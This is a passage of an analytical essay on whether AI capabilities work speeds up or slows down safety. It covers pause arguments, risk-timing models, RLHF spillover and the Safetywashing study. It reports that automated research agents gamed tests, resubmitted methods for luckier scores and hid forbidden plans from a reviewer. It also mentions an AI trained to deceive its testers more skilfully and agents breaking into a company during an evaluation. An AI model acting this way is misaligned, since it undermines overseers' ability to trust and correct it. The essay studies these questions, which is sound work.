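Belrose's other main argument against a pause is that safety researchers need feedback. They have to see how an AI system behaves, change something, and check whether the change worked. If governments had paused AI development in 2023, researchers could only have done this with models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought was already about as aligned as it could be.

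Belrose treats the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as an earlier pause. Safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory and ran a few small experiments. MIRI later said that its efforts had failed. Belrose thinks the computer scientist Stuart Russell's research programme, in which an AI learns what people want by assisting them, has also turned out to be mostly irrelevant to deep learning. She expects a new pause would have the same effect, and that plausible but false ideas would take hold because nobody could test them.

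Safety research's slow progress before 2020 is weak evidence that it needs capable systems to study. The field had few people and little money, which alone could explain the slow progress. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, MIRI's research would probably have failed even with capable models, and its failure doesn't show that newer methods will work. A pause in 2023 would also have left researchers with GPT-4 to study, which is very different from having no capable model.

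Belrose is also writing about a national or global pause. If one engineer turns down a job at an AI company, safety researchers still have almost the same models to study.

### Leaving safety work until late

If safety researchers learn more from systems that resemble AGI, it might seem sensible to save resources until those systems exist. Byrnes argues against this in *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023). He agrees that some work has to wait, since nobody can check an AGI's code for bugs before anyone has written it. But he thinks that people who leave most of the work until then will be in a bad position:

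- They will have very little time, because if they hold back their AGI, someone less careful may release another.
- They won't be able to hire many people quickly who already understand the problem.
- They may need years to convince other people of a counterintuitive idea, even if it is correct.
- They will find it hard to switch to a safer approach, because it would have to catch up with one that is nearly finished.

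Developers may also see a problem without being able to solve it. If they catch a near-AGI deceiving them and train it until the deception no longer shows up in their tests, they might only have taught it to deceive them more skilfully.

When Byrnes published the essay, a commenter complained that it misrepresented Sotala, who wants a longer period for useful safety research, not just for the last stage to begin sooner. Byrnes revised it but still thinks Sotala's argument relies on guessing what will hold back AGI, and in what order. For example, Sotala counts a better understanding of the brain among the things that could make later progress too sudden. Byrnes points out that the same knowledge could help people build AGI-like systems sooner, which is what Sotala wants.

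Another commenter wants the last stage sooner for a reason that doesn't depend on overhangs. Suppose AI systems will do much of the safety research, and three companies have the best systems, one of which uses them mainly for safety. About a third of the automated research then goes into safety. If five more companies catch up over the next two years and none of them cares much about safety, the share falls to an eighth. This argument works only if AI systems can do useful safety research before they become dangerous, which people could only guess at in 2023.

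### What AI systems have done for safety research

Two studies at Anthropic in 2026 provide some evidence. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to work out how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, learned from the results, and did better than human researchers. According to *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, a secondhand summary, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, while two human experts recovered 23% in seven.

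Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems. They chose ten ways models misbehave, such as deceiving people, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and tested the model on three to five tests. It could then build on its own results and those of the other agents. The rules barred the agents from using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers, and another AI system checked their code.

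The researchers measured success on each test as the share of the possible improvement that the agents achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed on each test. That mean falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so they couldn't do well by improving on one test and neglecting the others.

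Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over their ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. The comparison also favours the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result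 was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't consider it a direct contest. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher, so they can try far more ideas.

In most of this work, a frontier model did the research, and the models it studied had only 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by 2026 standards. One smaller experiment used a frontier model as the subject. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this as roughly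 15,000 times as efficient as its normal procedure. But the normal procedure has to address more than these ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that produced the 65% score.

The agents' misbehaviour may support Sotala's argument more than their successes do. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In 10, it made training data that imitated a test, and in 8 it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some attempts involved more than one kind). None of the methods they reported came from cheating. Researchers could not have observed an AI system misleading a reviewer about its experiments until AI systems could run experiments.

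Both studies gave the agents problems with a clear score, which much of alignment lacks. Bowkis, Davidsen Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that even without attempting sabotage, AI systems could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days. Experiments on those failures would be slow, so safety might improve more slowly than capabilities.

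### Some capable systems, or ever more capable ones?

The claim that safety research needs some capable systems is different from the claim that it needs companies to keep building stronger ones now. The evidence for the first claim is good. One commenter on Byrnes's essay, who agrees with him, accepts that alignment research would eventually have stalled if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years. But in 2023 he thought the field was still very far from learning all it could from the systems it had.

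Bensinger and Soares take the same view. Bensinger writes that "It's not as though we're hurting for ML [machine learning] systems to study today." He grants that a working AGI tomorrow would make some experiments easier, but thinks someone would accidentally destroy the world before researchers had learned enough from them.

The 2026 studies partly support Bensinger and Soares. One of the models Chen and colleagues used was Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024, and the agents still found ways to make it much less deceptive, so people still had more to learn from it. All of this research could have gone ahead if companies had stopped advancing after Opus 4.8. But if they had stopped at GPT-4 in 2023, researchers would have had no such agents to do the work or to observe cheating. Past progress in capabilities has therefore helped safety research, and more would probably help again, but that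 doesn't show that the help is worth the lost time.

Someone could also want stronger models for a while and then a pause. *Pause For Thought* (2023), on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a "surgical pause", which would take into account that safety researchers benefit from experimenting on advanced models. Knowing when to start the pause is difficult. Researchers would learn most from the strongest model that is still safe to study, but they may not know which one that is until someone has built a more dangerous one.

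If the graduate student takes a job making the next model stronger, safety researchers will get that model slightly sooner. This helps if they have run out of useful things to do with the current one. But companies release stronger models every few months, and researchers will probably still have things to learn from each model when the next one arrives.

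## When waiting is more dangerous than building

Soares argues for delay based on what safety researchers could do with an extra year before AGI. But a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also happen in that year, and an AGI that people can control might end such dangers. In that case, waiting would make AGI safer but leave people exposed to those other dangers for longer.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes these dangers as state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a situation, and it builds up for as long as the situation lasts. A large asteroid, for example, is more likely to hit the Earth by 2040 than by 2030 because there are more years in which it could happen. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from making a change, and people run it once. Nuclear weapons brought both kinds. The step risk was that the first test, in 1945,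 might ignite the atmosphere, a possibility physicists checked beforehand. Countries have kept nuclear arsenals ever since, and these are a state risk because someone could use them in any given year.

People who want AGI soon usually treat its arrival as a step that could end many state risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) repeats his 2002 argument that a superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. His argument assumes a system that is far beyond the human level and does what people want. An AGI that only matched a skilled professional might offer much less protection.

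### When a delay reduces the risk

Let p(T) be the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe if it arrives in year T. Let h be the yearly chance of a catastrophe from other causes that AGI would end. Humanity has to get through the years before AGI and then through its arrival, so:

chance of survival = e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T))

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second if p is falling. The derivative with respect to T is e^(−hT) × [−p′(T) − h(1 − p(T))], which is positive when:

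yearly fall in p > h × (1 − p)

Suppose p is 20% and h is 0.2% a year. A delay then helps if it cuts p by more than 0.2% × 0.8 = 0.16 percentage points a year. A fall from 20% to 19.8% would justify a year's wait, but a fall to 19.9% would not.

The threshold contains 1 − p because a catastrophe during the wait deprives humanity of a future only if it would otherwise have had one. If p is 90%, the threshold drops to 0.02 points. Someone who is very pessimistic about control therefore loses little by waiting, even if safety research is slow.

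Binder (2021) weighed the same two risks in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. This can happen because, at that level, little risk is left for safety research to remove. By the formula, if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once p falls to about 1.9%, which takes about 22 years starting from 20%.

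### Counting people who die while they wait

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might have cured many of them. The discussion so far leaves out these deaths because it counts only global catastrophes as harm. Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence would give people alive today the longest life expectancy.

He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and models this as a constant yearly chance of dying of 1/40, or 2.5%. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. His equations imply that a delay helps when:

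yearly fall in p > 2.5% × (1 − p) − 0.07%

The last term is there because people also live through the year they spend waiting. With p at 20%, the threshold is 1.93 points, twelve times the earlier figure. The graduate student's example assumed that a year's delay would cut the risk by two points, which is barely above that threshold. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay falls from about 22 years to eight months.

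However, the constant 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The rate is this low because many people are young, and it will rise as they age. At 0.75%, the threshold is about 0.53 points and the best delay is about eleven years, or slightly less once ageing is included. Counting present people still favors an earlier launch, but much less strongly than it would at a constant 2.5%.

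### The best moment to launch

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes people have an average of 40 years left to live without it and would have 1,400 if it succeeded. If p is the risk that it kills everyone, launching gives people longer expected lives when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%. This calculation leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower, so neither figure is a recommendation.

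His next model includes that option. It gives these delays:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
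| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If research is fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it is extremely slow, they die before it helps them.

The result also depends on how people value extra years. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years if people care 3% less about each year than the one before it. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. If extra years also matter less to someone who already expects many, the best delay is 1.1 years, and the risk at launch is still 17.9%.

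The most important version of the model for capabilities work separates the time until AGI exists from a pause before anyone deploys it. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, researchers can study the real system, so the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve months, then returns to 5%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

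In this scenario, hurrying to AGI and then pausing leaves a risk of about 10% at launch. Without a pause, the risk is 20% after hurrying and about 15% after taking the full five years. An engineer who speeds up AGI therefore makes the launch more dangerous if her company doesn't pause afterwards. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it has little time to pause alone. A government could impose a longer pause, but the ban might drive the work underground or never be lifted.

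Delaying the pause has another drawback. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of equal length at different points in development. A later pause can teach researchers more because they have stronger models, but it leaves people less protected from whatever the earlier models can do. Bostrom's models place the main danger at launch, so they give this drawback much less weight. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during an evaluation, which suggests that some dangers arise before deployment.

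### Whose future counts?

Most of the criticism concerns the values included in the model. Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They may want their children to be happy, humanity to continue, or the world to be one they understand. Another commenter argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

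Bostrom says in the paper that he deliberately leaves out future generations and that the paper doesn't support any particular policy. He told commenters that he doesn't endorse this approach as a complete moral view, but that it may be part of a better one and is worth working out separately. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out.

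Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks the paper could encourage reckless decisions whatever caveats it contains. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he expects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of extinction in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support that guess. Another commenter cites a study by Schubert and colleagues which found that people, when asked in the simplest way, don't consider extinction uniquely bad, but that doesn't show they would accept the gamble.

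This disagreement matters more than most of the technical ones. With the same 20% risk and safety progress, someone trying to maximise humanity's chance of survival would wait about 22 years, while someone following Bostrom's basic model would wait eight months. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count fully, even a very long delay can be worthwhile to make their existence more likely. Binder warns that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should, so a new safety technique could lead a selfish developer to launch while the risk to everyone else is still too high.

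### Growth as a way out of danger

Economists have reached a similar conclusion without assuming that AGI ends other dangers. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study technological progress as a whole. In their simplest model, the yearly danger depends only on the current level of technology. If progress doubles in speed, humanity spends half as long at each level and faces half the total risk from passing through those levels. For example, a society with nuclear weapons but no good defence against them would develop that defence sooner.

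Wealth may add to this effect. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. The danger could rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth would make some years more dangerous but bring the safe period closer. In a later version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

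Step risks weaken the argument. According to 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that running dangerous experiments earlier leaves their total risk unchanged, unless doing them faster makes each one more dangerous. If the yearly danger rises with the square of the speed, doing the same experiments in half the time makes each year four times as dangerous and doubles the total risk. Soares has a similar fear about AGI.

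For someone choosing a job, the model's most important assumption is that progress speeds up equally in every field. Like Yudkowsky's argument about economic growth, this assumption doesn't fit an engineer who works only on capabilities, so the model can support faster growth in general and still count against her work.

It is also uncertain whether greater wealth would make society safer. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose objections Harris summarises, points out that in Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model the danger comes from consumption, although new technology seems a more likely cause. Thorstad also doubts that spending more would be enough to control the risks, or that real societies would spend as much as they should. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the model applies while humans are still in charge, and that a failure to coordinate could stop the danger from falling.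 Competing AI companies may fail to coordinate in this way, since each gains from its own progress while everyone shares the risk.

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run AI that raises growth but carries the same chance of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. If AI also makes them live longer, they should accept far more risk, for much the same reason as in Bostrom's model. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds safety research during a pause. A correction in August 2025 showed that the best choice is sometimes to pause first.

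### What the inputs rest on

The number of people who die each year and the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds are both well measured, but the claim that superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that level is speculation.

There is also fairly good evidence that natural disasters contribute very little to h. If they alone posed a risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would have had about a one in 500 million chance of lasting 10,000 years, and our species is roughly 300,000 years old. Human-made dangers are much harder to estimate. The chance of going 81 years with nuclear weapons and no such catastrophe, as the world has, would be 85% if the yearly danger were 0.2% and 44% if it were 1%, so the record is only weak evidence about which figure is closer. The danger of engineered pandemics has an even shorter history. Nobody knows how much of either danger AGI would remove.

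Estimates of p and how much it falls each year are almost entirely judgement. Researchers can measure whether a method makes a model less deceptive on a test, as Chen and colleagues did, but nobody can convert that result into percentage points of catastrophe. A threshold of 0.16 points is far smaller than the disagreement about p. Anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival and accepts that h is near 0.2% should favor delay if they think safety research is making even modest progress. They should prefer hurrying only if they believe that h is much higher or that delay has other harmful effects.

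### If AGI adds dangers

The condition for delay assumes that state risk ends when AGI arrives. Suppose instead that humanity faces a yearly risk k afterwards. Over a fixed period, such as the next century, a delay then helps when:

yearly fall in p > (h − k) × (1 − p)

Here h is the yearly risk of catastrophe before AGI, k is the yearly risk after it, and p is the one-time risk from building it. If k equals h, AGI doesn't reduce the yearly risk, so any fall in p is a reason to wait. If k is higher than h, waiting can help even if safety research doesn't lower p. For example, if h is 0.2%, k is 0.3% and p is 20%, waiting reduces the total risk unless p rises by more than 0.08 percentage points a year.

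AGI could remain dangerous long after it is invented, as nuclear weapons have. Several countries or companies might have AGIs and use them to develop weapons against each other, and aligning each AGI with its owner wouldn't prevent this. People could also lose control gradually as they handed more decisions to AI systems, a possibility that *The Economics of p(doom)* distinguishes from sudden extinction.

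Bostrom's life-expectancy argument is harder to overturn this way, because the medical benefits could outweigh a moderate increase in danger. In his model, however, the 1,400-year life expectancy comes from a yearly death rate of 0.07%. Adding a 0.3% chance of extinction each year would cut life expectancy to about 270 years. Launching immediately would still be better than never launching if p were below about 85%, but people would gain much less from success.

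Weaker AI systems could also make waiting more dangerous, for example by helping more people build biological weapons. That would raise h and be a reason to reach AGI sooner, if AGI would protect people. But capabilities work also produces those weaker systems, so an engineer who makes them stronger may shorten the dangerous period while making each year of it worse.

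## Safety research that also speeds up capabilities

If a graduate student turns down a job making models stronger and does safety research instead, her choice may not delay AGI. The company will probably hire someone else, and her safety research may itself make models more capable. Suppose her replacement contributes 90% as much to capabilities as she would have. Her choice then reduces capabilities research by only 10% of one engineer's output. If her safety research advances capabilities by 20% of an engineer's output as a side effect, AGI arrives slightly sooner than if she had taken the job.

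Safety research can speed up capabilities when a safety method makes a model more useful, when understanding a model shows people how to improve it, or when safer products attract users and investors whose money pays for the next model.

The route through understanding is the hardest to judge. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Later that year, researchers at Stanford used a test based on induction heads to find out why an alternative to the standard network design was worse at language, and then improved it. Interpretability research can therefore improve capabilities, but one improvement to one design is not enough evidence to estimate how much it hastens AGI. There is far more evidence about the other two routes, and most of it concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback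 (RLHF).

### How human feedback works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Someone normally has to write a rule for calculating the reward, which is hard for a task like scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had a neural network learn the reward from people instead. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, r:

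chance that a person prefers clip 1 = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If clip 1 scores one point higher than clip 2, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers clip 1. The simulated robot then trained to earn high predicted scores while people kept comparing new clips. About an hour of human time was enough to teach it to do a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting such a method. It would let people use reinforcement learning for many more tasks, and it would help them tell an AI system what they want, so that it doesn't pursue the wrong objective. Both benefits come from the same ability, so nobody could get the safety benefit without some of the commercial one.

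Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They first trained the model on examples of good answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained the language model to earn high scores from the reward model.

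People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often on tasks like summarising a text. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the requests their customers made, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model. A company that cared only about sales could have chosen to invest in alignment for the same reason.

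The training also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", and they removed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. Human feedback therefore added little to what the model could do on these tests, but made its existing abilities much easier to use.

Some researchers argue that developers may not adopt a safety method if it has a high alignment tax, meaning that it makes a system much less capable or much slower to develop. This makes it hard to keep safety research from speeding up capabilities, because companies are quickest to adopt the safety methods that improve their products.

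### Christiano and his critics

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in November 2022. Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method between 2017 and 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer (0.3% of four years is about four days).

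Christiano thinks the effect was small because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He also argues that companies would have developed training from human feedback once they needed it, and that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He compares holding back useful alignment methods to opposing a simpler tax code in the hope that people will resist new taxes.

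On the benefit side, he says that most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in deeper problems such as how people can judge work they don't understand. Proposed solutions, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same techniques as RLHF, so RLHF had to work before anyone could test them.

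Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought human feedback was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that its launch was equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, out of a total of $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano gave more credit to the free, convenient chat interface and to most people not having noticed how good language models already were.

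Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI one to four weeks closer. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected much of the new money to go directly towards AGI, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to human feedback. Half of the lowest estimate is about four days, and half of the highest is eight weeks. At the invented rate used for the student, two percentage points of risk for each year lost, four days would add about 0.02 points and eight weeks about 0.3 points. Christiano's work would need to have done about fourteen times as much good to justify the larger increase as to justify the smaller one.

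A comparison of two OpenAI models provided a partial test. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, including its own most highly rated ones, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Other commenters pointed out that the models' training data may also have differed. Because both models learned from human ratings, the comparison tests reinforcement learning more than human feedback as a whole.

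Habryka's evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards users in February 2023. He relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough to sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did. Habryka's example still shows a weakness in Christiano's comparison. A company may care less about a model's average answer than about how often the model embarrasses it, and ordinary tests are a poor measure of that.

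Another critic argued that if companies would have developed human feedback anyway, Christiano's safety work achieved nothing either. Christiano replied that timing matters, since most research only brings a discovery forward. This is right, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits. If his team brought human feedback forward by a year, safety researchers could study it and companies could sell it a year earlier.

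The best argument against him, which he raised himself, is that safety researchers could have left human feedback to the companies for a few years without delaying the later work much. He had expected more advanced methods, such as debate, to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. His estimate of the harm may well be right, but the benefit was smaller than he had hoped when he started.

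### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure how closely safety and capabilities are linked. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capabilities as progress in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. A model that does well on one usually does well on the others, so a single number can summarise most of the differences between models.

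To find that number, they put all the benchmarks on the same scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is the weight the analysis gives that benchmark. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model is always safer, −100% means it is always less safe, and 0% means there is no tendency either way.

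| Safety benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Converses well, as judged by another model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
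| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capabilities. Researchers had used QuALITY, a reading test, in experiments on supervising AI systems smarter than people. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena roughly measure how well a model gives answers people like, which is what human feedback trains it to do.

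The results are good evidence that a company can raise many of its safety scores just by training a larger model. They are much weaker evidence of spillover, which runs the other way, from safety research to capabilities. A correlation across models doesn't show which way the effect runs, and it could also arise because the richest companies both train the largest models and do the most safety training. To measure spillover, researchers have to apply a safety method to one model and compare its capabilities before and after, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT. Even this comparison leaves out the effect of extra sales on the next model.

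The choice of test also matters a lot. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common calibration measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1%. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a more accurate model scores better even if its calibration is no better. The study can therefore show that a benchmark is misleading, but not that a whole field of safety research is really capabilities research. It didn't cover interpretability because that field had no well-established benchmarks.

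With only 26 models, each correlation is also imprecise, so a measured value of 62% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The correlations may change as models improve. Ren and colleagues suspect that ANLI, a test made of questions that earlier models had answered wrongly, once measured something distinct from capabilities, but by 2024 its correlation with capabilities was 81.5%.

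They advise working on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. If the student chooses a problem like sycophancy, which got worse as models became more capable, companies are less likely to make her research unnecessary by training a bigger model. But a low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a benchmark is good or guarantee that a solution will have no commercial value. Customers might pay for a model that tells them when they are wrong.

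### When more safety than capabilities isn't enough

Researchers often defend a project by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares rejects this defence and thinks most such projects do more harm than good. He thinks that even a project that makes two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress usually gives up time for research that must be done in sequence, in exchange for work that could be done in parallel, as in his toy model.

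Soares's objection fails if a project saves more serial time than it uses up. Suppose AGI is 24 years away and the slowest line of alignment research needs 25. A theorist finds a result that takes three years off that line but also brings AGI a year closer. AGI then arrives in 23 years and the research takes 22, so researchers finish a year before AGI instead of a year after it. Soares would probably accept this example. He is more favourable to theoretical research that might hasten AGI, partly because he thinks it advances the serial work.

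The objection can also fail if the spillover is tiny. If Christiano's work on human feedback really brought AGI only a few days closer, a fairly small improvement in safety would justify it, even if all of that improvement came from work that many people could have done in parallel. Soares is right that the ratio of alignment to capabilities doesn't settle the question, but neither does the existence of some spillover. Someone has to estimate how much sooner a project would bring AGI and how much difference its safety results would make.

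Conjecture's warning about incentives also applies to these estimates, especially since most of the ways a project could help alignment lie in the future, as one reply to Soares points out. Ren and colleagues describe similar pressures. Researchers may present their work as safety research to win grants, companies may do so to look responsible, and others may accept the label because the work comes from a well-known safety team.

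### Would successful alignment make the world safer?

Soares wants alignment research to succeed before AGI arrives. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, worries that superintelligence would be dangerous even if that research succeeds. He thinks the main danger is the power it would give people, whether or not anyone loses control of it. Quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and he expects superintelligence to find useful and dangerous knowledge together. Some of that knowledge might let a small group cheaply make something that could kill most of humanity.

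Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doesn't expect these limits to last. Armies and open-source developers will want different ones, and people with a copy of a model can remove its limits. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to give far more help with making pandemic agents.

Nielsen accepts that alignment reduces some risks, but he argues that it also speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities by making AI easier to sell. He calls it a form of "market-supplied safety", because companies have commercial reasons to pay for it. They have much less reason to pay for protections that mostly benefit everyone else, such as measures to stop dangerous technologies from spreading. He would like more people to work on those protections instead.

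Some evidence suggests that useful and dangerous abilities grow together. In the Safetywashing study, more capable models nearly always contained more knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse. When they prompted InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. But Nielsen doesn't estimate how much alignment research speeds up AI. Christiano and Habryka's figures, which are guesses about a single method and a single product, range from days to months.

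Nielsen thinks the best reply, which is close to Bostrom's argument, is that people could use superintelligence to defend themselves, for example by improving the screening of orders for synthetic viruses. He answers that societies usually fix problems after they appear, which may be too slow if superintelligence produces new dangers very quickly. How much this should worry the student depends on which danger she thinks is larger. If she expects people to lose control of AGI, she can agree with Nielsen about the commercial effects of alignment research and still think it is worth doing. If she thinks control will be fairly easy, his argument gives her a good reason to work on something like biosecurity instead.

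### Keeping results secret

Researchers can try to prevent spillover by not publishing. In November 2018, MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes the policy as applying to its research overall. According to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, MIRI adopted the policy because it feared that AGI might come soon and that its own results could speed up AGI's arrival.

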